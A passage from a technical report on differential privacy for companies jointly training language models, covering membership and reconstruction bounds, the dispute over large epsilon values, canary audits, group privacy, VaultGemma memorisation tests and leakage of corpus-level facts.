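| 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 4.3% |
| 3.26 | 82% | 57% | 32% |

For comparison, VaultGemma's published guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$ allows at most 7.4% true positives at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The false-positive rate matters because a rival may check many candidates. Suppose they test 1,000 documents, ten of which are in the corpus. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they get about ten false alarms on average. If each document has $\mu = 1$, they find about one of the ten real ones on average, so most alarms are wrong. If $\mu = 3.26$, they find about eight at the same false-positive rate. If they raise the threshold to allow only 0.1% false positives, they find five or six, with about one false alarm, so most alarms are right.

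A cautious attacker can be confident about a few records even at $\mu = 1$. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, calculate how often an attacker can be right when claiming that a record is present, if each candidate is equally likely to be present or absent. An attacker who finds only 1% of the records that are present can be right in 96% of these claims at $\mu = 1$, and 81% at $\mu = 0.5$.

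### Recovering an unknown record

The limit for a record the rival has never seen depends on $\kappa$ (kappa), the chance of guessing the record without the messages. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) introduced this approach in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* and called the guarantee reconstruction robustness.

Imagine a run that never used the record. Its messages contain nothing about the record, so a guess based on them is right with probability at most $\kappa$. A correct guess in this run plays the same role as a false alarm in the membership test, and $\mu$ limits how much more likely it can become when the peer does use the record. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, give the limit for Gaussian noise:

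$$\Pr[\text{correct reconstruction}] \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \mu\big).$$

The table applies this formula to four secrets. One hundred messages with $\mu = 1$ each have a total $\mu$ of 10, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 92.

| Secret | $\kappa$ | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 3.26$ | $\mu = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equally likely diagnoses | $10^{-1}$ | 39% | 98% | over 99.99% |
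| Random four-digit code | $10^{-4}$ | 0.33% | 32% | over 99.99% |
| Random six-digit code | $10^{-6}$ | 0.009% | 7% | over 99.99% |
| Random 20-digit key | $10^{-20}$ | $7 \times 10^{-17}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 77% |

Choosing $\kappa$ is the hard part in practice because it depends on what the attacker knows and wants. Nobody could guess a patient's whole letter word for word, but a rival may want only the diagnosis, which may have just ten plausible values. Balle and colleagues therefore let the user define what counts as a successful attack. For a photograph of a car, success might mean recovering only the number plate.

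The formula uses the $\mu$ for removing a record, even when the attacker is choosing between versions of it. If a contract contains one of two equally likely prices, $\kappa$ is 1/2 and the limit at $\mu = 1$ is 84%. The replacement definition gives the same figure, because in the worst case the average messages for the two versions are two standard deviations apart, and an attacker who picks the version whose average is closer to the observed message is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

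Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tested how close a real attack can come to the limit. Their attacker sees every noisy gradient, knows all the other training records and has a shortlist of ten candidates for the missing one. The attacker

1. subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy gradient;
2. measures how well the remainder lines up with each candidate's clipped gradient;
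3. adds up these measurements over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Against an image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the success rate came very close to the theoretical limit at $\varepsilon$ of 1, 10 and 100.

Hayes and colleagues also found that $\varepsilon$ alone does not determine the risk. They compared training runs on MNIST that all had $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. When each batch contained about 1% of the data, the limit on the attack's success rate with ten candidates was roughly 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each batch contained nearly all the data, the limit was roughly 35% and the attack reached 32%. A peer whose rivals know its batches should expect the higher figure, because $\varepsilon = 4$ then corresponds to $\mu = 0.92$, for which the formula gives 36%.

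Later work assumes the same strong attacker but refines the limit on its success. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) separates what training reveals from how uncertain the record was beforehand. What training reveals depends only on the sampling rates and noise multipliers, so a model with more parameters does not need a separate analysis, and the bounds for several training runs add up. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) aims to prevent reconstruction with less noise by limiting how much the possible versions of a record can differ. At a fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this doesn't lower the attacker's calculated chance of success, because the noise shrinks along with the sensitivity.

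### The dispute over large epsilons

Some researchers consider a guarantee with $\varepsilon$ above about 10 close to worthless. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) supports this view with a procedure that publishes one particular person's record 99% of the time if it is in the database, yet satisfies the definition for any $\varepsilon$ of 14 or more. The definition allows this if the procedure also publishes that record about once in a million runs when the person is absent, because $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows. It concludes that developers who use a large value must test the protection by experiment, so they lose the main attraction of a formal guarantee, which was that it made such tests unnecessary.

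The other side points out that attacks often fail at much larger values of $\varepsilon$. Balle and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct a missing image from a finished model. The attack worked on models trained without differential privacy but failed at any reasonable $\varepsilon$, including values far too large to prevent membership inference. They also proved that if a record consists of $d$ numbers about which the attacker knows almost nothing, an $\varepsilon$ that grows more slowly than $d$ makes reconstruction extremely unlikely. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) is critical of large values but cites US Census Bureau experiments in which a larger $\varepsilon$ still protected against an attack.

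A peer shouldn't rely on the failed attacks against finished models, because its rivals see much more than the finished model. When Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker every intermediate gradient, reconstructions improved by orders of magnitude at large $\varepsilon$. But without a shortlist of candidates, the attack began to work well only at $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

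Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, defends large values of $\varepsilon$ with an example about surveys. A respondent who answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 75% of the time, and falsely otherwise, needs an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the respondent instead picks from 3,790 emoji, the same rate of truthful answers needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that a value many people consider very high can give a level of doubt that survey respondents have long accepted. But someone who reads the answer gains far more in the emoji case, where their chance of knowing the truth rises from one in 3,790 to three quarters, than in the yes-or-no case, where it rises from one half to three quarters.

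The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they consider different attacks. The sceptics are right that a guarantee of $\mu = 3.26$, where $\varepsilon$ is about 25 for VaultGemma's $\delta$, does not hide whether the peer used a document. A rival with a copy of the document can detect its use 82% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. The sceptics' opponents are right that the same guarantee protects a random 20-digit key in the corpus, because a rival has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

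The sceptics' example also allows for any procedure with a given $\varepsilon$, but a peer knows that its own procedure uses Gaussian noise. With $\varepsilon = 14$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Gaussian noise has a $\mu$ of about 2.6. An attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a record can then succeed at most 1.6% of the time, compared with 99% for the procedure that publishes the record.

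### Reporting mu or the whole curve

A single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair can overstate an attacker's chances. One message with $\mu = 1$ satisfies $(4.38, 10^{-5})$-differential privacy. At 1% false positives, that pair alone allows a true-positive rate of up to $e^{4.38} \times 1\%$, or 80%, but the real limit is 9.2%. Gomez and colleagues give a similar example from a published image classifier with $\varepsilon = 8$. At 10% false positives, the pair alone allows a true-positive rate of up to 99.95%, but the real limit is 61%.

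Pairs with different values of $\delta$ are also hard to compare. With Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ gives slightly better protection than $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, because $\mu$ is 1.26 in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that developers report $\mu$. A numerical accountant first computes the whole trade-off curve between true and false positives. The developer then finds the smallest $\mu$ whose curve never understates the attacker's chances, and measures the gap between the two curves. If the gap is below 0.01, reporting $\mu$ overstates the attacker's greatest advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) by at most two percentage points. In their tests, the gap was below 0.01 for DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps.

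VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 falls outside that range, and a single Gaussian curve describes its risk poorly, so the full curve would be more informative. If a peer adds Gaussian noise and assumes its rivals know every batch, $\mu$ is exact. But nobody can recover a finite $\mu$ from an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair alone, because the pair also allows procedures that occasionally publish a record in full.

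Kulynych and Honkela recommend $\mu \approx \varepsilon/5$ as a cautious conversion from the older $\varepsilon$ scale when $\delta = 0$, or $\varepsilon/3$ if rare events don't matter. Dividing by five turns the traditional limit of $\varepsilon = 1$ into $\mu = 0.2$. A record used once then needs noise of five times the clipping length, and an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate could have a true-positive rate of at most 1.7%.

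Regulators offer little help with choosing epsilon and delta. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that they know of no data protection authority that has set values for them. The European Data Protection Board's July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation cover AI models but do not mention differential privacy. In the United States, NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues). Brännvall and colleagues note that NIST's guidance discusses practical tests of differential privacy but does not explain how to validate them.

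Values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are also hard to interpret without context. In *"We Need a Standard"* (2025), experts discussed what a privacy label for differential privacy should contain. Besides $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, their answers included the privacy unit, the mechanism, the deployment model (who adds the noise and whom users must trust) and the results of practical tests. For a peer, the label would also need to state whether $\varepsilon$ depends on keeping the batches secret.

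### Auditing with planted examples

An accountant gives an upper limit on the privacy loss, which is valid only if the software does what the proof assumes. An audit gives a lower limit. The auditor plants an unusual example, called a canary, in some training runs but not in others, and then tries to tell from the outputs which runs contained it. Differential privacy limits the true-positive rate (TPR) to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate (FPR) plus $\delta$, so the auditor's success implies

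$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) describes this calculation and replaces the two observed rates with cautious confidence limits. Suppose an auditor flags 300 of 1,000 runs with the canary and 10 of 1,000 runs without it. The observed rates give $\ln 30$, or 3.4. Using 95% confidence limits of 27.6% and 1.7% instead lowers the result to 2.8.

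This would be strong evidence against a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1, but it would not confirm a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 3, because a better attack might produce a higher result. The number of runs also limits what the auditor can show. Even with no false alarms in 1,000 runs, the false-positive rate could plausibly be 0.3%, so the lower limit on $\varepsilon$ can't exceed about 5.8. Demonstrating an $\varepsilon$ of 25 would take more than 200 billion runs.

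An auditor can learn more from the same results by assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. The counts in the example then rule out any $\mu$ below about 1.5, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.2 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) supports a similar approach by proving that the combined score of a canary in DP-SGD approaches a Gaussian distribution.

Training a large model thousands of times for an audit is impractical, so newer methods use a single run. The auditor includes a random selection from hundreds of canaries in the training data, then guesses which ones the model trained on. The lower limits on $\varepsilon$ from these audits are often far below the proven upper limit. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports average lower limits of about 0.7 and 1.0 for two canary designs, tested on an image classifier trained with $\varepsilon = 10$.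 At $\varepsilon = 1$, the results were close to zero and varied widely between runs.

A low $\varepsilon$ measured in an audit may mean that the real privacy loss is small or that the canaries were a poor test. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) used 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries to audit a defence. The defence filtered out about 75% of them, which substantially lowered the measured $\varepsilon$. A private record that looks normal might pass through such a filter, and the audit would then provide little evidence of its risk.

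Such tests have been better at exposing mistakes than at confirming guarantees. Annamalai and colleagues used them to find the flawed shuffling shortcut, and Jin and colleagues used them to find the rounding problem in Opacus. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) extends auditing to differential privacy libraries, using partial access to their internals.

Brännvall and colleagues warn that a weak audit can miss a faulty program, and suggest checking each test on cases where the leakage is known. A peer could do this by switching off the noise in a trial run on public text. If the audit still reports no leakage, it is too weak to rely on. They also caution against averages. A test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand can miss real leakage that affects several records in a thousand, and those records may be the unusual ones that most need protection.

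For language models, how well an attack measures privacy also depends on the type of attack. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 with different amounts of noise in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*. Membership attacks on the finished models gave little indication of how much privacy the noise provided, because they work mainly when a model has overfitted its training data. Attacks that reconstructed text from gradients were more informative. A peer in a joint run should therefore audit the messages it sends, because testing the final model would not show what rivals can read in them.

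### Which attacker fits joint training

Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every other record, sees every noisy output and can influence the training. When a company releases only a finished model, few attackers have nearly as much knowledge, access or influence. But in a run like Covenant-72B, every participant has the starting model and the training settings, can read all the messages and helps determine the next shared model.

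An attack can be easier if the attacker can influence the model that clients receive. Faustini and colleagues tested an attack in which a malicious server sends clients a model with its attention layers disabled, so that their updates expose more of the text. A Covenant peer has less control over the model, because the run averages its update with about sixteen others and rescales updates with unusually large norms. The privacy guarantee holds in either case, because clipping limits each record's contribution whatever model the peer receives.

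The least realistic assumption is that the attacker knows all the other records. A rival looking for one private sequence in a Covenant message usually doesn't know the other 5,759, and the gradients from those sequences obscure the gradient from the private one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why differential privacy with a large $\varepsilon$ can stop realistic attacks. If the peer adds noise in every local step, the calculated limit also doesn't account for rivals seeing only the combined result of the steps.

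The real risk is therefore probably lower than the calculated limit, but a peer can't easily tell by how much, because a rival may have licensed part of the same corpus or may recognise the public text in it. The peer also can't correct a mistake later. Brännvall and colleagues compare the updates in federated learning to repeated releases of model weights, which nobody can withdraw once others have copied them. A rival can store today's messages and try again when better attacks appear or more of the corpus becomes known. The limits based on $\mu$ would still hold for the same $\kappa$, but a low score in today's audit doesn't guarantee that later attacks will fail.

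## From one record to a whole proprietary corpus

The limits in the previous section apply to one privacy unit, which in language-model training is usually a single sequence. But many of a developer's secrets span many sequences. A contract template may recur in hundreds of files, and the mix of data in the corpus depends on all of its files. A guarantee for single sequences protects such secrets much less than it protects a secret contained in one sequence.

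### Groups of records

Suppose Gaussian noise protects each sequence with parameter $\mu$, and a report fills $k$ sequences. Deleting one sequence moves the average message by at most $\mu$ standard deviations, so deleting all $k$ moves it by at most $k\mu$. Dong and colleagues prove this bound for every mechanism that satisfies Gaussian differential privacy and show that it cannot be tightened in general. In concentrated differential privacy, where $\rho = \mu^2/2$, $\rho$ grows by a factor of at most $k^2$. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves this and notes that the Gaussian mechanism reaches the bound exactly.

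As with repeated copies of a document, this worst case occurs only if all $k$ sequences enter the same message, and putting them in separate messages reduces the factor to $\sqrt{k}$. A peer that places the sequences at random must either assume the worst case or calculate how likely it is.

If the developer has published only an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair, an outsider can apply the definition once for each deleted sequence. Two steps give

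$$P(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}P_1(S) + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}P_2(S) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities after one and two deletions. After $k$ steps the pair is

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big).$$

VaultGemma's pipeline can draw a document up to seven times, but its privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$ applies to each copy separately. For seven identical sequences, the group-privacy rule gives $\varepsilon = 14$ and $\delta \approx 2 \times 10^{-5}$. The text can then make an outcome up to 1.2 million times as likely, compared with 7.4 times for a single copy. With thirteen or more copies, $\delta$ exceeds 1 and the rule provides no guarantee.

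Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, quotes a simpler and looser form of the rule, which gives a $\delta$ of about $9 \times 10^{-4}$ for the seven copies. It also causes numerical problems because the program must use an extremely small $\delta$ for each record. For 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 1, batches of 1% of the data and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite $\varepsilon$ for groups of nine or more. Unlike the general rule, Ganesh's own method takes into account that the noise is Gaussian and that a random batch rarely contains the whole group. It computes the probability of drawing each possible number of group members in a step and passes these probabilities to a numerical accountant. The result is exact, up to rounding, for an attacker who sees every step.

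A peer can count copies of a record only in its own corpus. If three peers hold the same report and each protects it with $\mu = 1$, the combined protection against someone who reads all their messages is only $\mu = \sqrt{3}$, and $\varepsilon$ rises from 4.38 to about 8.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. *ULDP-FL* (2023) addresses this problem for people whose records are spread across several organisations. In its calculations for groups of up to 64 records, with typical training settings, $\varepsilon$ grows rapidly with group size.

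### Two tests of VaultGemma's memory

Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. The developers took about a million samples of that text, spread uniformly across the source collections, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. The paper *VaultGemma* reports no matches, even when differences of up to 10% were allowed. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had reproduced some of its training text.

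In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran almost the same test on text that a model is much more likely to remember. Each of their sequences occurs at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and its first half has only one continuation there. VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly for 7.6% of the 14,460 sequences, compared with 10.9% for Gemma2-2B. With five attempts per sequence, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

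Both results are consistent with the guarantee. If a model trained without a certain sequence would produce the sequence's last 50 tokens with probability $p$, training on that sequence can raise the probability to at most $7.4p + 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, which is still practically zero for text that nobody could guess. The guarantee therefore predicts no matches for unpredictable text that occurs once, but it implies almost nothing about text with many copies.

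The two tests together also suggest how rare such text was in Google's sample. If a share $f$ of the million samples had been as easy to extract as the Pile sequences, Google should have found about $76{,}000f$ exact matches. It found none, so $f$ was probably no higher than about one in 25,000. An average over the whole corpus can therefore show no leakage even when a small class of repeated text remains exposed.

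Diwan and colleagues could not check whether their sequences were in Google's training data. Text that occurs five times in one public collection probably occurs in many other places on the web, so a match doesn't show that the model leaked any particular document. For predictable text, a match may not even show that the model was trained on the passage.

One of their examples is harder to dismiss. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 hexadecimal digits that looks random, VaultGemma produced the second half. The chance of guessing 20 such digits is about one in $10^{24}$, so the model must have learned them. By the general rule, if a given hash appeared in seven or fewer training sequences, the model would complete it in at most about two training runs in 100,000, so this hash almost certainly appeared in more than seven.

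The comparison between the models doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because Gemma2-2B has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama-3.2-1B, which is closer in size but had different training data, reproduced 10.7%. Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for contact details, and two of the answers contained real people's details. They checked these against public web pages, but caution that the matches are not calibrated evidence of memorisation, because nobody can confirm memorisation without access to the training data.

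Private text may well be repeated inside the company, even though it wouldn't be on other websites. An engineer may have pasted the same access key into fifty configuration files. A peer can remove exact copies before training, which is much more practical than adding enough noise to protect fifty sequences at once. It is much harder to find one fact worded differently in fifty emails. Google acknowledges this limit in its announcement of *VaultGemma*, saying that the model will in general be able to provide a fact if many sequences contain relevant information, though it essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one.

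### Facts about the corpus

Differential privacy doesn't try to hide facts that many sequences share, and the mixture of a corpus is an extreme case of such a fact. In slides introducing NIST's guidelines, Near and colleagues list "useful information about the population" among the things a privacy-preserving analysis should reveal. When a rival studies a peer's messages, that population is the peer's corpus.

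A rough calculation shows how little the noise hides about the corpus. Suppose a rival wants to know whether code makes up 40% or 45% of a peer's corpus. Assume that each code sequence's clipped gradient has a component of $0.1C$ in some direction where other text has none, and that the peer adds noise with $\sigma = C$ in every local step. A Covenant-style step uses 192 sequences, so the higher share adds 9.6 code sequences on average and shifts the gradient sum by $0.96C$. The noise and the random variation between batches together have a standard deviation of about $1.2C$, so one step reveals little. Over 138,000 steps (30 in each of 4,600 rounds), however, the difference grows to almost 300 standard deviations, even though a sequence used once still has $\mu = 1$ over the whole run. The calculation ignores compression and assumes that the rival can find the direction, for example by computing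 gradients on public code.

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define distribution inference as a game. The trainer secretly picks one of two data distributions, draws a dataset from it and trains a model, and the attacker has to identify which distribution the trainer used. In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Suri and Evans name competitors in federated learning as possible attackers. They conclude that differential privacy doesn't reduce the risk, because it obscures only individual contributions.

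The attacks vary widely in strength. In a shorter companion paper, *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), Suri and Evans trained small networks on US census records. Their best attack could tell a dataset with no white people from one that was 87% white 99% of the time. When the choice was between 38% and 65% women, it was right only 63% of the time. An earlier paper had reported 97% for the second comparison, but accuracy fell when Suri and Evans ensured that the attacker and the trainer shared no records.

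Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the whole mixture from a model's weights. The attacker needs the model from before and after fine-tuning, as well as labelled examples of each type of text that might be in the mixture. The method

1. blends the two models in 15 different proportions, to imitate the stages of training;
2. computes gradients for the examples at each stage and measures how far each would have pushed the model towards its final weights;
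3. averages these scores for each type of text;
4. converts the averages into estimated shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network.

Huang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with three to ten categories, using 40 different mixtures for each. With the neural network, the estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 points for GPT-2. Assuming equal shares would have given an error of 15.4 points. For BERT, a simpler method based on membership inference was off by 6.3 points, and the fixed formula was off by 8.6.

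The results for GPT-2 are modestly better than guessing. The neural network also needs training on other models with known mixtures. The fine-tuning sets had only 5,000 examples, and Huang and colleagues leave large language models to future work. They also did not test models trained with noise. A participant in a joint run could read each peer's updates separately, an advantage they lacked. Real intermediate checkpoints may help less than expected, since the method did better with blended models than with real checkpoints.

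### Defences for corpus-level facts

A peer could hide its data mixture with group privacy, treating all the sequences that differ between two mixtures as one group. Raising the share of code from 40% to 45% in a corpus of 27 million sequences changes more than a million of them, and the noise would have to cover their combined effect.

Distribution privacy needs less noise because it protects only specified facts. The developer lists pairs of distributions that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as one with 45% of a certain kind of record and one with 55%. The guarantee has the same form as differential privacy, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but it compares datasets drawn from the two distributions instead of datasets that differ in one record. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) sets the noise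 in proportion to the distance between the average outputs under the two distributions. This method assumes that the two output distributions have the same shape and differ only in position.

A test of the method used five statistics, such as average age, calculated from groups of 100 census records. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of a group earned more than \$50,000. Without noise, an attacker guessed correctly 75% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's accuracy fell to nearly 50%. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the error in the published statistics was about 35, compared with 1,540 for noise based on group privacy. Adding noise only in the directions that reveal the secret, and counting the natural variation in the data as part of the noise, lowered the error to 13.

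This approach would be difficult to use for gradients. The peer would have to know how its average gradient changes with the mixture at every stage of training. The direction that reveals the share of code also likely overlaps with the direction that makes the model better at code, so noise there would remove some of what the peer is trying to contribute. The guarantee also doesn't cover any fact the peer forgot to list.

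Another option is to change the data before training. In *QuanText*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) prepare several alternative mixtures, randomly select one of those closest to the real mixture, and have a language model rewrite the texts to match it. For example, a few texts about climate change might switch from a positive to a negative tone. They also vary properties correlated with the secret, because an attacker could otherwise use those properties to infer it.

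In tests on 3,000 tweets, an attacker estimated a secret proportion by asking a language model to classify the released texts. The attacker's estimates stayed close to the truth when the texts were synthetic ones from two differentially private methods, with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 4. QuanText's strongest setting raised the attacker's average error from about 1 percentage point to 10, but lowered a combined text-quality score from 0.85 to 0.77.

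QuanText's formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits how much seeing the texts can multiply the attacker's chance of naming the secret share correctly. For the tweets, this factor is $2^{11}$, or 2,048, at the strongest setting, so an attacker who begins with a one-in-10,000 chance could succeed up to 20% of the time. At the setting with twice as many alternatives for each one that can be selected, the factor is about four million, so the guarantee gives no protection. Both figures assume that the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that writing style reveals nothing about content.

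Peers in a joint run can hide their mixtures more simply by agreeing on one mixture in advance. Each peer then draws its training text in those proportions, whatever else it owns, so the messages reveal proportions that everybody already knows. This leaves some private text unused, and it doesn't hide differences within a category, such as which programming language most of the code is in.

### A limit on total leakage

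Some guarantees can also limit everything a recipient learns about the corpus, without listing particular facts. Information theory measures such a limit in bits, or in nats of about 1.44 bits each. Suppose a peer clips its whole message, with $d$ entries, to length $C$ and adds Gaussian noise to every entry. The message is then a transmission over a noisy channel, and the standard formula for the capacity of such a channel limits the information in it:

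$$I \le \frac{d}{2}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{C^2}{d\sigma^2}\Big) \le \frac{C^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The second step uses the fact that $\ln(1+x)$ is never larger than $x$. The limit on each new message holds whatever the recipient has already read, so $T$ messages together reveal at most

$$\frac{TC^2}{2\sigma^2} \text{ nats}.$$

The messages reveal at most $\mu^2/2$ nats of information about the peer's entire dataset, where $\mu = \sqrt{T}\,C/\sigma$ is the total privacy parameter for removing that dataset. With $\mu = 1$, thousands of messages together reveal less than one bit about the whole corpus. With $\mu = 10$, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 92, they reveal at most 72 bits, or nine bytes.

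*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) applies the same kind of limit to a single record and shows that a mechanism with concentrated privacy parameter $\rho$ reveals at most $\rho$ nats about it. If the record consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, the paper's theorem implies that any reconstruction has a relative squared error of at least $e^{-2\rho/d}$. This minimum is 82% for $\rho = d/10$ but only 0.2% for $\rho = 3d$. The paper also describes an attack on linear regression that succeeds once $\rho$ is well above $d$, so the theorem's dependence on $d$ is about right. If the data vary in only $s$ directions, reconstruction begins to succeed near $\rho = s$.

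A corpus of billions of tokens contains very many independent details. So if the privacy unit is the whole peer, a guarantee that looks worthless by the usual standards can still prevent a rival from copying more than a small part of the corpus.

### What record-level noise does for a corpus

Noise that protects single sequences gives a much weaker limit on total leakage, because the clipped gradients of many sequences can add up. For $n$ records, the general limit is $\rho n^2$ nats, which *Towards Instance-Optimal Private Query Release* (2018) states in bits. One VaultGemma step uses about 518,000 sequences, whose combined gradient could be up to 518,000 times the clipping length. The capacity formula, with a billion parameters and a noise multiplier of 0.614, gives

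$$\frac{10^9}{2}\log_2\Big(1 + \frac{517{,}989^2}{10^9 \times 0.614^2}\Big) \approx 4.7 \text{ billion bits}.$$

The batch contains about 530 million tokens. If a good language model needs roughly 2 nats to specify each one, the whole text amounts to 1.5 billion bits, so the limit would allow a single step to reveal all of it. (Google released only the final model, so this matters for a peer that copies the settings, not for VaultGemma itself.)

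That limit is reached only if the sequences have a great deal in common. If they are independent, the message reveals at most $n\rho$ about the corpus instead of $n^2\rho$. The total is the sum of what the message reveals about each sequence, given the ones before it. For independent sequences, telling the attacker all the others as well can only increase each term, and the guarantee for one sequence limits the increased term to $\rho$. With VaultGemma's noise, $\rho$ is 1.9 bits for each use of a sequence, so the limit for the whole batch is about 990,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the information in the batch's text.

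Real sequences are not independent, but the same argument works in two stages. The messages reveal some information about what the sequences share, such as their topic, style and methods. If the sequences otherwise differ only in unrelated details, the messages can reveal at most $n\rho$ more to an attacker who already knows what the sequences share. A peer with an equal share of Covenant-72B's main phase would use about 27 million sequences once each. If each sequence has $\mu = 1$, all the messages reveal at most 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes, about the unshared details. The full corpus holds about 20 gigabytes of information at 2 nats per token.

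Record-level noise can therefore stop a rival from recovering a tenth of a publisher's archive page by page. It does not comparably limit what the rival can learn about what the pages have in common, which may be the valuable part. A developer who paid experts for a million worked solutions may care less about any one solution than about the methods that recur in them. Morris and colleagues used this kind of shared information to produce substitute documents that trained a similar model without resembling the original text.

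### The price of hiding a whole peer

To hide the shared information too, a peer has to make its entire dataset the privacy unit. If it clips each finished update to length $C$ and adds noise once per round, its total $\mu$ over 4,600 Covenant-sized messages is $68C/\sigma$. Keeping that total to 1 requires noise with $\sigma = 68C$ in every entry.

The message has 72.7 billion entries, so the noise vector has length about $68C \times 270{,}000$, or $1.8 \times 10^7\,C$. The update in the message has length at most $C$. The table shows how the noise and the limit on leakage change with $\mu$.

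| Total $\mu$ for the whole peer | $\sigma$ per entry | Length of noise in one message | Most that all messages can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68C$ | $1.8 \times 10^7\,C$ | 0.7 bits |
| 10 | $6.8C$ | $1.8 \times 10^6\,C$ | 9 bytes |
| 1,000 | $0.068C$ | $18{,}000\,C$ | 90 kilobytes |
| 100,000 | $0.0007C$ | $180\,C$ | 0.9 gigabytes |

Over many rounds, the updates can add up while the noise partly cancels. But even if every update pointed in the same direction, the accumulated noise at $\mu = 1$ would be 270,000 times as long as the accumulated signal. Sending fewer messages doesn't change this ratio, because each message needs less noise but there are fewer updates to add up.

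If twenty peers share the noise through secure aggregation and all their updates agree, the ratio falls to about 13,500. Bringing it down to 1 would take around 270,000 such peers. Protecting each participant's whole dataset is therefore more realistic for an app with millions of users than for a group of twenty companies.

At $\mu = 100{,}000$, the accumulated noise for the same twenty peers would be only about an eighth as long as the signal. The guarantee would still limit a rival to learning at most about 0.9 gigabytes of information, roughly a twentieth of a 20-gigabyte corpus, but that is more than enough to hold every password in it. The corpus's mixture can be described in far less space. Its shares of six kinds of text, to the nearest percent, take only about 27 bits, so by this measure even $\mu = 10$ does not rule out a rival learning them.

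### Drug companies and trade secrets

Drug companies have already trained models together on data they would not show each other. In the MELLODDY project (2019–2022), ten of them trained shared models to predict how chemical compounds behave. Each company kept its compounds and test results on its own systems, and secure aggregation hid its individual updates from the others. In the AI Structural Biology (AISB) network, companies fine-tune a model of protein structures on their own data without pooling it. Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which opened in 2025, gives smaller biotechnology companies access to its models and uses federated learning to improve those models with the companies' data.

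Neither federated learning nor secure aggregation limits what the combined update reveals, so a consortium that wants a numerical bound on that leakage also needs clipping and noise. The unit of protection would also matter. Noise calibrated to single compounds could hide whether a company had tested a particular molecule, but the update might still reveal which diseases the company was working on if hundreds of its compounds had the same target.

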